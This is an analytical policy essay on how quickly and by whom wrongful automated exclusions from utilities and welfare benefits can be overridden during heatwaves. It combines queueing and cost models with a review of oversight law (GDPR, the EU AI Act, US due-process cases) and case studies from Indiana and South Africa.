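Studies of daily deaths give some idea of which pattern to expect. *The main and added effects of heat on mortality*, which covers 33 Chinese cities, separates the effect of a day's temperature from the extra effect, if any, of several hot days in a row. Under one definition of a heatwave, the risk of death rose by 9.7% on the hot day, and the effect fell sharply from the next day. *Temporal variation in the association between heatwave and mortality from mental disorders*, a study of one Chinese megacity, also found that the risk was concentrated on the hot day and the two days after it. The danger to someone without cooling therefore probably follows the temperature closely, so a forecast of rising heat suggests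 the rising pattern in the table.

Researchers disagree about whether a long run of hot days adds to the risk of death beyond the effect of each day's temperature. In the 33 cities the added effect was at most 3.9%, compared with 22–37% for temperature alone. *Heatwaves and Mortality* tried 20 definitions of a heatwave, and under seven of them more people died on heatwave days than on equally hot days outside a heatwave. That analysis controlled only for the temperature on the same day. A Swiss study, *Explorative Assessment of the Temperature–Mortality Association to Support Health-Based Heat-Warning Thresholds*, found no added effect once its model included delayed deaths from earlier hot days. The two results may be compatible, because such deaths could account for some of the apparent effect of duration. Either way, the third hot day can be worse than the first for someone waiting without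 power.

A value of h estimated in one place may also be wrong in another. *Heat Waves in the United States*, which covers 43 communities, found that each additional 1°F in a heatwave's average temperature raised the relative risk of death by 4.39% in the Northeast. The effects were much weaker in the South, and cities such as Dallas and Charlotte had no increase in deaths during heatwaves. All these studies compare weather with deaths across whole populations, in which most people presumably had electricity, so none gives a value of h for someone whose cooling has just stopped.

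### How a busy queue slows down

The fourth step of correction, the decision itself, usually involves a review queue. If staff can review μ cases a day and λ cases arrive, the average time from joining the queue to getting a decision is W = 1/(μ − λ) days. The formula applies when cases arrive at random, review times vary randomly around an average, and λ stays below μ. With capacity for 50 reviews a day:

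| Cases arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 45 | 90% | 4.8 hours |
| 48 | 96% | 12 hours |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day |

When the number of cases rises by less than a quarter, from 40 to 49 a day, the average wait becomes ten times as long, because random arrivals come in clusters. At 40 cases a day the reviewers have ten spare slots, so they can clear a cluster of ten extra cases in about a day. At 49 they have one spare slot, and clearing the same cluster takes about ten days. Customers then wait a day for a review that takes half an hour, even though a manager who sees staff busy 98% of the time may think the office is efficient.

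The formula treats the whole team as one fast reviewer. If five people each complete ten reviews a day and share one queue, the average time at 40 arrivals a day is about 3.7 hours, because each review alone takes 2.4 hours. If each reviewer instead has a separate queue that receives eight cases a day, the average rises to 12 hours, because one reviewer can be idle while another has a backlog.

The table assumes that review continues day and night. If the office opened for only eight hours a day and people reported problems at all hours, two-thirds of cases would arrive while it was closed and wait an average of eight hours for it to open. That alone would add more than five hours to the average wait across all cases.

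### A three-day surge

When λ exceeds μ, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. If a heatwave raises arrivals from 40 to 80 a day for three days while capacity stays at 50, the backlog grows by 30 cases a day and reaches 90. If staff take cases in order, the last of the 90 waits 90/50 = 1.8 days, or about 43 hours.

After arrivals return to 40 a day, the reviewers shrink the backlog by only ten cases a day, so clearing it takes nine more days. Someone who asks for a review four days after the surge ends still has 50 cases ahead of them and waits a full day.

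The backlog averages 45 cases over the 12 days, which adds up to 540 days of waiting. If every case is a wrongful exclusion and h is 2% throughout, about 11 people come to serious harm. In 12 ordinary days, about one person would. Three-quarters of the waiting comes after the surge, so the estimate of 11 is too high if the heat ends when the extra cases do.

Suppose the office has to decide every case within 18 hours, the limit that US energy-aid law sets for life-threatening crises. If it can review C cases a day, the backlog after three days is 3(80 − C), and the last case waits 3(80 − C)/C days. Setting this wait equal to 0.75 of a day gives C = 64. The office therefore needs capacity for 14 more reviews a day than it had, from the first morning. If the extra reviewers start on the second day, capacity has to reach 70, and if they start on the third, it has to reach 80. They also have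 to stay until they clear the last case from the surge. If capacity fell back to 50 as soon as arrivals dropped, the last person would wait 23 hours.

Reducing the number of cases works as well as adding reviewers. With capacity still at 50 a day, the office would meet the 18-hour limit if 62 cases a day arrived during the surge instead of 80. The office could achieve this with an automatic hold that prevents some exclusions, or by finding a single fault behind many cases and reversing them as a batch. The 18 hours cover only the decision, and the other four steps of correction take extra time.

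### Taking urgent cases first

Reordering the queue helps when some people are in much more danger than others and staff can tell who they are. It does not reduce the total time people spend in the queue, because staff complete the same number of reviews, so it would prevent no harm if everyone faced the same h.

Suppose that one case in five is urgent, with a daily risk of 8%, and that the others face 0.5%. The average is still 2%. The table compares three ways of handling the surge, with the numbers harmed covering the whole 12 days:

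| | In order of arrival | Urgent first | Urgent first, but staff miss a quarter of urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a recognised urgent case at the end of the surge | 43 hours | About 1 hour | About 1 hour |
| Wait for the last of the other cases | 43 hours | 51 hours | 49 hours |
| Expected number harmed | 11 | 3 | 5 |

Most of the benefit goes to the 120 urgent cases. The average wait for the other 480 rises from about 22 hours to 27, and the expected number harmed among them rises by about 0.5. This is a good exchange by this measure, but it leaves the 480 worse off, and the office should tell them that they will wait longer.

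The last column matters most in practice because a person whom staff wrongly place in the slower group waits up to 49 hours at the higher risk. People who live alone, or who are too confused to describe their condition, are the most likely to be misplaced this way. Sorting also takes time. If reviewers spent three minutes classifying each of 80 cases a day, they would use four hours, a sixth of their daily capacity, and the backlog after three days would reach about 115 cases instead of 90. It would be better for the call-taker to sort cases by asking one or two questions during the call.

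*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines who loses under a strict order of priority. In its basic model, an agency has a fixed number of places and fills them from the highest category down. Everyone above the category where places run out gets a place, people in that cut-off category have an equal chance at the remaining places, and everyone below it gets nothing. If the cut-off category has n people, each additional person in a higher category lowers the chance of everyone in the cut-off category by 1/n. Growth in the lower categories does not affect those above.

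Review queues delay people instead of refusing them, but under a strict deadline a delay has much the same effect as a refusal. On a surge day with 16 urgent cases, the reviewers have 34 slots left for the 64 other cases, so just over half of those can get a decision that day. If extreme heat pushed the urgent cases up to 50 a day, they would fill every slot and none of the other cases would be decided that day.

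Priority rules can also favour groups that aren't named in them. Moon and Guha modelled a rule that put families ahead of single adults for housing, using the shelter population of a large North American city in October 2024. With enough places for 5% of the people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees would receive one. Refugees' chance was 1.1 percentage points higher in absolute terms and 26% higher in relative terms. As places become scarcer, the relative gap can become very large while the absolute gap still looks small. A similar effect could arise if a utility put customers with a medical certificate first, because that rule would favour people who have a doctor to sign one.

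Giving families a fixed 70% of the places and single adults 30% reduced the relative gap to 13%. In a heatwave, though, fixed shares could seriously delay urgent reviews. If the office reserved ten of its 50 daily reviews for non-urgent cases and 50 urgent cases arrived each day, ten people at the higher risk would join the backlog every day. Strict priority is probably right while the heat lasts, provided that staff can move a case up when new facts arrive and that someone checks who keeps ending up at the back of the queue.

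### When to restore service before the review

Provisional relief avoids most of this waiting, but some of the people who receive it will not be entitled to it. To decide whether it is worthwhile, let p be the chance that the exclusion is wrong, H the cost placed on one serious harm, and c the daily cost of serving someone ineligible. Each day without service costs p × h × H in expected harm to people who were wrongly excluded. Each day of provisional service costs (1 − p) × c in service to people who were not entitled to it. The organisation should restore at once if

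p × h × H > (1 − p) × c.

The length of the review does not appear, because a longer review multiplies both sides equally. Solving for p gives p > c/(c + hH). With c at $10 a day and H at $100,000, the result depends heavily on the danger:

| Daily risk h | Restore at once if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 91% |

On a dangerous day, restoring everyone's power is worthwhile even if only one disconnection in 150 was a mistake, but on a mild day the organisation can reasonably wait for strong evidence of error. The organisation therefore does not need a precise estimate of p in extreme heat, although records of how often working services make mistakes would help for the middle rows of the table.

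The test needs only the ratio of H to c, so the organisation does not have to put a price on a death or a heatstroke, which some people will object to. The ratio is the number of days of unearned service the organisation would accept to prevent one serious harm, 10,000 in this example. An organisation that refuses to choose a ratio still uses one implicitly whenever it decides how long to leave people disconnected.

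If reconnection takes two hours and a decision takes ten minutes, staff may as well decide before restoring the service. Repeatedly reconnecting and disconnecting a household would also add a fixed amount to the right-hand side, which matters more when reviews are short.

The size of c depends on the service. For a utility, c may be little more than the debt it never recovers. For an emergency benefit that people spend at once, c is closer to the full payment. For an ambulance on a day when every crew is busy, c could be another caller's life. The case for provisional relief is strongest where helping one person does not deprive anyone else of urgent help.

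The inequality leaves out the harm that heat does to people who were not entitled to the service. If the organisation counts that harm equally, restoring power prevents h × H in expected harm for every disconnected person, and the test becomes h × H > (1 − p) × c. Even if the software made no mistakes, so that p was zero, restoring power would be worthwhile whenever h was above c/H, which in the example is a daily risk of one in 10,000.

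This changes the answer for someone like Katherine Korman, whose disconnection broke no rules. The new test barely depends on p, so the organisation learns little by reviewing each account and may as well use an automatic hold.

Counting harm to eligible and ineligible people equally is a moral choice. Someone who thinks a utility owes less to a customer who has not paid could give harm to ineligible people a weight w between 0 and 1, which makes the left-hand side [p + w(1 − p)] × h × H. With p at zero and h at 2%, a weight of 0.5% would justify restoring power at a cost of $10 a day. If a hold led some customers to put off paying, c would rise, but with p at zero and w at 1, it would have to reach $2,000 a day before it outweighed the harm in this example.

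### A limited supply of overrides

The calculations so far treat each decision to restore service separately. But in many offices staff can make only so many exceptions, because places are scarce or a manager will start to ask questions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides over time.

In each period of the model, two households compete for one place. The standing rule gives it to the household that is worse off. The caseworker can override the rule and give the place to the other household if that one would benefit more. The gain from overriding is the difference in benefit, or zero if the rule already made the better choice. The caseworker has K overrides for T periods and knows the gain in the current period but not in later ones.

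The best strategy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override for later. Let V(τ, k) be the most benefit the caseworker can expect from τ remaining periods with k overrides left. The threshold is V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1), the difference that one more override would make from the next period onwards. The threshold is low when the caseworker has plenty of overrides left.

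With two days and one override, the rule is easy to work out. On the second day there is nothing to save for, so the caseworker uses the override for any positive gain. The value of saving it on the first day is therefore the average gain on the second. The next table gives two invented patterns of gains with the same average:

| | Similar gains | Rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gain each day | 0 (50%) or 5 (50%) | 0 (50%), 1 (45%) or 41 (5%) |
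| Average gain, which is the threshold on day 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Override on day 1 if the gain is | 5 | 41 |
| Chance of using the override on day 1 | 50% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, a caseworker who takes the first positive gain can expect a total of 3.75 over the two days. One who passes over the gain of 1 and waits for 41 can expect about 4.4. Saving overrides does more good when a few cases matter far more than the rest.

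Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often the caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains but not on its scale. If every gain becomes 100 times as large, so does the threshold, and the caseworker overrides exactly as often as before. In one simulated family of distributions, spreading the gains more widely reduced the chance of using the single override in the first period from 32% to 20%. They also associate similar gains with early overrides, but their simulations support this less strongly. When gains were moderately even, overrides were spread almost evenly over time, and only an example with almost identical gains led to slightly more overrides in the first of two periods.

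### What the St. Louis records show

To compare the model with real decisions, Pokharel and colleagues used records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, because the city adopted a formal scoring tool only later, so the researchers trained a decision tree, a short series of questions about each household, to predict the usual placement from 34 characteristics. They counted an override whenever a caseworker's choice differed from the prediction.

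*Discretionary Trees* (2023), by the same researchers, introduced this method. It tested the idea, from the theory of street-level bureaucracy, that frontline officials apply policy by handling most cases with a few simple rules. It found that caseworkers were also highly consistent when they departed from the rules, which suggests that many overrides reflected shared judgment rather than random error. But because nobody recorded the caseworkers' actual routine, the tree has probably mislabeled some decisions as overrides.

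About 21% of placements counted as overrides. Compared with Tuesday to Friday, the odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays and 24% lower at weekends. If the Tuesday-to-Friday rate was 21%, the rate would be about 25% on Mondays and 17% at weekends. Overrides were less common in November, December and June than in October, when the US federal financial year begins.

This pattern is consistent with a caseworker using overrides early, but Pokharel and colleagues do not claim that it proves the model. Fewer staff work at weekends, and difficult decisions may wait until Monday. Households may also arrive in worse condition after waiting all weekend. The researchers checked whether the link between spare places and overrides grew stronger over the financial year, as it might if staff were rationing a yearly budget, and found no sign that it did.

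The connection with available housing is better evidence that scarcity affects judgment. After a week in which more households had left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to override the tree's prediction of housing and send people to a shelter. A typical increase in departures was associated with 19% lower odds of such an override. When the tree predicted transitional housing, caseworkers sent around a third of households to a shelter instead, which shows that an override can also make someone worse off.

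The weekend drop matters during extreme heat, whatever its cause, because disconnected houses get just as hot on weekends. If a correction channel depends on staff or supervisors who work only on weekdays, anyone who loses service on a Friday evening may wait up to two days longer for a correction.

### Why a heatwave breaks the override budget

The model assumes that gains in different periods are independent, so a serious case today does not change the likelihood of one tomorrow. In a heatwave, however, one customer in danger on Monday usually means that there will be more on Tuesday, and a forecast can show that Thursday will be worse. Under the threshold rule, a caseworker with five overrides for the week would then have good reason to refuse moderately urgent cases on Monday and save the overrides for Thursday.

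That would be a mistake in practice, because the model drops a household once the caseworker has passed it over, while a customer refused on Monday is still without power on Thursday. If her daily risk follows the rising pattern from 0.5% to 4%, an override on the first day prevents nearly all of the harm. If the caseworker saves the override instead, it may go to the same woman after she has collapsed. Waiting also gives her no chance to recover, unlike a household in the model, which receives the usual service.

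Good timing also cannot make up for a budget that is too small. If 20 people need an override within three days and staff can make only five, 15 go without, whichever five the staff choose. When heat makes every case ten times as dangerous, the best use of a fixed budget still gives the same override rate, but each refusal does ten times as much harm. Staff cannot solve this problem by being more selective, so the organisation has to increase the budget.

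The assumption that the caseworker can see the gain is also doubtful. An agent looking at an unpaid bill may have no information about the customer's health or the temperature in the home. Pokharel and colleagues reasonably suggest that the threshold could apply to the expected gain when the signal is uncertain, but an agent who knows very little will rarely recognise the exceptional case worth saving an override for.

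The hard limit on overrides in Pokharel and colleagues' model suits services with fixed capacity, such as transitional housing and ambulance fleets. They also name intensive care as a setting where staff should save overrides for rare disasters. The limit fits electricity reconnection less well, because reconnecting one household does not stop the utility from reconnecting the next. If a utility allows its agents five exceptions a week, its own policy creates the scarcity. In the model, a caseworker who has at least as many overrides as periods remaining should override whenever it would help, because the threshold falls to zero.

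## What the law says about who may override and how fast

Limiting agents' overrides is a policy choice for an organisation, but the law restricts that choice. Some rules determine who has authority to depart from a system's output, and others set how soon a remedy must arrive. A legal system can have strict rules about authority but loose deadlines. Under EU data protection law, for example, people can often demand that a human reconsider an automated decision, but the organisation has a month to respond.

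### Who has authority to depart from the output

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as stopping a benefit would. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, as it often would for a public benefit, that law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them.

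Many countries have copied this approach. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The word "solely" weakens the rule, because it may exempt decisions that an employee approves without reading. In their guidance, European regulators reject such token involvement. The EU's highest court closed another gap in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

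Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Once these duties apply, an agency would breach the Act if it assigned oversight of such a system to a call-taker with no power to override it.

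The high-risk uses in Annex III include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. They also include AI that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching ambulances, or sorts emergency patients. The duties for these high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Frontline staff in Europe will therefore work at least one more summer without them.

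Even then, the Act will not cover many automated exclusions. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the balance rule that cut off the prepaid customers in Grayson. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, which does not obviously include a program that selects unpaid accounts. The GDPR can apply to both, since it covers any automated processing of personal data.

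The UK loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act replaced a general ban with permission subject to safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it and let them make representations, contest the decision and, as before, obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so they will affect many decisions about disability benefits.

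New Zealand may go further with its Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, due for its first reading in late May 2026. The bill would allow automated decision-making for any decision on benefits, according to the Green Party (2026), which opposes it. The party argues that a computer cannot weigh the consequences of refusing someone help, and that caseworkers exist to make that judgment. But a caseworker might still be able to change a decision that software made first. For human override, the wording on who can reopen a decision therefore matters more than the permission to automate.

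In the United States, federal rules reserve decisions about certain benefits for "merit staff", civil servants whom the state hires under rules meant to keep politics out. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rules conflict with others that push states to outsource their technology, and that states may have to either break the staffing rules or miss their deadlines. In the pandemic, claims at state unemployment agencies rose to as much as 33 times the normal volume, and for much of 2020 over a third of applicants waited more than a month for benefits. A contractor answering the phone in such a surge may notice an obvious error but have no legal power to correct it.

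### The rule against fettering discretion

Some authority to override automated decisions is older than any law about computers. In the UK and other common-law countries, a public body with a discretionary power may adopt a policy for using it, but may not apply the policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. Lawyers call such rigidity *fettering* discretion. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because an authority may have a firm rule, provided it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

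Officials who use software can easily break that condition without meaning to. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) conclude that uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably" breaches the rule. They also identify a risk of improper delegation. When Parliament gives a power to a minister, normally only the minister or the department's employees may use it, so an official who simply accepts the output of a private company's software may have handed the decision to someone with no right to make it. Zerilli and his colleagues surveyed six other countries and found that such questions were not yet a major legal concern in any of them.

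The rule applies only where officials have discretion, and many benefits leave them none because anyone who meets the conditions must receive the money. A caseworker who corrects a mistaken income figure for such a benefit is applying the law accurately rather than making an exception. The rule also generally binds only public bodies, so a private electricity company can give its agents as little discretion as its licence and regulator allow.

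Broad discretion also creates a legitimacy problem. If two households in the same position call on the same afternoon and only one gets its service back, the other has reason to feel wronged, even if the first override was correct. Green cites US evidence that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. The judges had full authority to override, and their overrides widened racial disparities in pretrial detention.

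When staff override a decision without recording the reason, a supervisor cannot tell a corrected error from a favour, and a court reviewing the next refusal has nothing to compare it with. Suspicion of favours can also lead governments to remove staff discretion altogether. According to the writer Virginia Eubanks in NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* (2018), when Indiana's governor promoted the automation of the state's welfare system in the 2000s, he kept citing one case in which two caseworkers had colluded with recipients to steal about $8,000. The state then replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres.

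Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for each override, and Green recommends testing whether these requirements help. In a heatwave, an agent can write a one-line reason in a minute, but waiting for a supervisor can take all night. Reviewing the record the next day would still expose unequal treatment without making the customer wait.

### Deadlines and when each clock starts

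The GDPR's right to human intervention has a slow clock. Under Article 12, an organisation must respond to a request within one month of receiving it, and it can add two more months for complex or numerous requests. Other laws use much shorter limits where delay could endanger someone:

| Procedure | Time limit | Clock starts when | What is due by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crisis energy aid | 48 hours, or 18 if life is at risk | The household applies | Help that resolves the crisis |
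| US expedited food aid | 7 calendar days | The household files its application | Benefits the household can spend |
| Expedited appeal to a private Medicare plan | 72 hours | The plan receives the request | A decision |
| Review of a Medicare patient's hospital discharge | 1 day | The reviewer has the information it requested | A decision |
| French emergency order (*référé-liberté*) | 48 hours | The court receives the application | A judge's ruling |
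| Human intervention under the GDPR | 1 month, extendable by 2 | The organisation receives the request | A response on the action taken |

The queue calculations use an illustrative 2% daily risk of serious harm for a person without cooling. At that rate, the person would have a 1.5% chance of serious harm over 18 hours, 3.9% over 48 hours and about 45% over 30 days.

None of the deadlines in the table is measured from when the service stops, so the time a person spends learning of the exclusion and reaching the right office does not count. Suppose a household loses power at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the local energy-aid office does not take applications until 8 a.m. on Monday. The office's 18-hour limit then starts 62 hours after the power went out. If the office takes the full 18 hours, it meets its deadline, but the household has been without power for 80 hours.

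Of these rules, the crisis energy rule requires the most by its deadline. The calculations in the previous section applied the 18 hours to the decision alone, but the statute requires some form of assistance that will resolve the crisis. The rule covers only eligible households, and an agency often meets it by promising to pay the utility, which still has to restore the power. Federal regulations also lift both time limits in a disaster area for as long as the disaster makes them impracticable. A catastrophic heatwave with widespread power cuts could therefore suspend the deadline when people most need help.

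Expedited food aid is fast partly because the agency can leave most proof until after the first payment, though it must verify the applicant's identity first. The aid is for households with almost no money, such as those with less than $150 in monthly income and no more than $100 in cash or savings. It gives provisional relief to new applicants, whom most protections against cut-offs do not help.

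Under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, a private plan must expedite an appeal if a doctor indicates that the ordinary timetable could seriously jeopardise the patient's life or health. This spares the agent from judging the danger but requires the patient to find a doctor. The plan can extend the 72-hour limit by up to 14 days in some circumstances, such as when it needs more evidence and the delay is in the patient's interest. The hospital review avoids much of the harm of waiting by limiting what the patient owes. A patient who requests it by the day of discharge does not have to pay for extra hospital care received before noon on the day after the decision.

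In France, someone who believes that a public body has infringed a fundamental freedom in a serious and clearly illegal way can apply directly to an administrative court for an urgent order, without a lawyer. The judge has 48 hours to rule and can order any measure necessary to protect that freedom. In 2012 France's highest administrative court accepted that a serious failure to provide emergency shelter could meet this test. But the threshold would exclude many ordinary mistakes, and a person confused by heat is unlikely to draft a court application.

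### Goldberg v. Kelly and benefits that continue during a dispute

The US Supreme Court considered the harm of waiting for a hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before stopping their payments and let them object in writing, but offered a full hearing only afterwards. By five votes to three, the Court held that this violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. Before stopping payments, the city had to tell recipients its reasons and hold a hearing where they could speak and question witnesses in front of an impartial decision-maker.

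The Court's main concern was that a wrongly excluded recipient might lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting, and would then find it harder to fight the decision. As Ho and colleagues note, the Court favoured "uninterrupted provision" for eligible people. It accepted that some ineligible people would keep receiving money that the city might never recover. Justice Black, dissenting, predicted that governments would respond by investigating new applicants more thoroughly before giving them anything, which would make them wait longer.

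Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a hearing before the government ends disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need. It set out three factors for courts to weigh: the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. These factors resemble the terms in the inequality for provisional relief, and extreme heat sharply raises the first.

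Programme rules apply the principle by continuing benefits while an appeal is pending. In Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, a recipient who requests a hearing before the cut-off date generally keeps coverage until the decision. The state can try to recover the cost if the recipient loses. Food aid has a similar rule, but payments do not continue past the household's approved period. Federal law also protects people in some data matches. As The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* points out, a 1988 act bars agencies from ending benefits because of a computer match until they have verified it and given the person a chance to respond.

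These protections work only if a letter arrives and someone reads it in time. A recipient who misses the deadline loses the service before contesting the decision.

The Supreme Court extended part of this reasoning to electricity in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Before cutting off service, a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them take the complaint to an employee who could correct the bill. This is close to a constitutional right to a frontline override. But it covers billing errors, not danger from heat, and under a 1974 ruling it generally does not apply to privately owned utilities.

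### Omega Young's appeal

Omega Young, a 50-year-old woman in Evansville, Indiana, had ovarian cancer that had spread to other organs. In the autumn of 2008 she received a letter asking her to recertify for Medicaid. According to NPR, she called the local office to explain that she could not make the appointment because she was in hospital. The state ended her benefits anyway for "failure to cooperate". Eubanks told NPR that Young could no longer afford her medication or rent, and that she lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009.

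Eubanks says that Young won her appeal the next day, but a newspaper report from the time gives a slightly different sequence. Advance Indiana's *More On Daniels' Welfare Privatization* (2009), a political blog post, reproduces part of the Indianapolis Star story. It says that an employee of a local council on aging represented Young at a hearing in February, and that a judge ruled for her "a few weeks later". The state reinstated her benefits on 2 March, so that may be the date they returned rather than the date she won. The story describes the issue as one of "quality of life" rather than life and death, and her sister said Young knew she was dying. The case is good evidence that an appeal can succeed too late to help, but it does not show that the cut-off killed her.

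It is also unclear how much of the decision was automated. IBM led the group of companies that ran the new system, but the Indiana governor's office (2006) had announced that state employees would make all final eligibility decisions. If they did in Young's case, a human with legal authority either did not learn that she was in hospital or did not act on it. The rule about missed appointments was fixed, and the single fact that she was in hospital should have been enough to set it aside.

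The Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011) describes a similar case. An 80-year-old woman lost her Medicaid payments because she did not call an eligibility hotline on a day when she was in hospital with heart failure. She relied on help from relatives for months, until legal aid lawyers got the payments restored. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) uses records of nearly three million recipients to compare Indiana counties with and without the automated system. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food aid, 24% in cash aid and 4% in Medicaid. Some of those people may not have been entitled to benefits, but falls this large make it unlikely that these were isolated mistakes.

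In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the state's notices did not adequately explain denials. The ACLU, whose Indiana branch brought the case, says people had to submit as many as 20 or 30 documents, and the agency sent them letters about a failure to cooperate. Someone who receives such a letter cannot tell which document is missing, so a vague notice also slows the correction.

The Indiana Lawyer's *Medicaid applicants facing ‘tremendous hurdles’?* reports that in another case, the state's Court of Appeals accepted that a judge hearing an appeal did not have to consider information missing from the original application. A judge with full authority to reverse a denial could therefore rule without considering the document that proved it wrong. Since 2017, federal rules have required state Medicaid agencies to offer faster hearings when the normal wait could endanger someone's life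 or health, a guarantee Young did not have.

### The South African relief grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about eight million people. Applicants must apply online, and software checks their details against official databases and their bank accounts. Anyone who receives more than R624 a month is ineligible. This income check is a fixed rule, although The Conversation's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) presents the case as one about AI.

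Under that rule, a deposit can easily be mistaken for income. In Daily Maverick, two members of the legal centre that represented an outside adviser to the court give the example of a person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral. The bank check treats the money as income, and the applicant has no chance to explain. An appeal may not help. Roberts (2026) reports the complaint that the appeals process repeats the same checks, and checking the same data again will usually produce the same answer, even if it is done quickly.

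On 23 January 2025 the High Court of South Africa (2025) found that the regulations created barriers that excluded eligible people, and declared one of the central provisions unconstitutional. It also ruled that failing to pay approved applicants was unlawful. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case, estimates that 10–15% of approved beneficiaries go unpaid each month, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). If that is right, roughly a million people each month have been approved but are still waiting to be paid.

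The High Court ordered the government to accept SRD grant applications in person and to raise the grant and its income threshold over time. The orders have not yet changed the system because the government appealed (Sowetan, *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant*, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government warned compliance could cost up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges asked whether an online-only system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills.

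The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled when Damons (2026) reported on the case on 25 November in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. That was 22 months after the High Court's decision. The government's cost figure covers expanding the grant as ordered, most of which has little to do with correcting errors. Letting an official accept proof that a deposit was funeral money would cost far less, but applicants are waiting for both in the same lawsuit.

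Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act also covers automated decisions. It provides for a chance to make representations and for information about the logic of the decision. An applicant could receive both without reaching a human who has the power to change the result. The text therefore supports Green's survey, which lists South Africa among the countries whose laws do not explicitly guarantee human intervention, over the Daily Maverick article, which describes the section as guaranteeing it.

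### Green's objection to oversight requirements

Green argues that most of these laws rely on an ability that people lack. He cites evidence of automation bias, and adds that when people do depart from a system's output, they often replace a good recommendation with a worse one. Training reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong output more. Requiring "meaningful" oversight does not help much if the law never defines the word. He also objects that a right to human intervention after the decision puts the burden on someone who has already been harmed and may not know the right exists.

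His second criticism, a political one, is that legislators who believe a human will catch the errors are more willing to approve a system that makes many of them. When harm follows, the agency can blame the employee. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But he and the companies that supplied the system had made the decisions that gave investigators a poorly performing tool.

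Green would keep human oversight. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that staff can oversee it effectively, and then get approval through a public process. If a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who overrides a risk score is making another prediction, often with no better information than the software had. But a caseworker who hears that Omega Young was in hospital on the day of her appointment has a fact that the system lacked, and can confirm it with one call. Green's findings do not rule out that staff could do well at the narrower task of correcting decisions using such facts. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,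 in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

In several places Green cites, judges used their discretion to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. A rule that lets agents restore a service but not remove one would prevent that kind of harm. Agents could still help some callers and unfairly refuse others. Some people would also receive service they were not entitled to, an outcome the Court accepted in *Goldberg*.

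The rule against fettering requires an official to listen to new information even if the policy is right in nearly every case, so a person's right to a hearing does not rest only on better accuracy either. This answers only part of Green's objection, since an official can listen and still defer to the system's recommendation. Some evidence suggests that institutions can make such deference less likely. Zerilli and colleagues examined 35 systematic reviews and found signs that people rely on algorithms more critically when they are accountable for the result. Green accepts that design can help, for example by having staff reach a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation.

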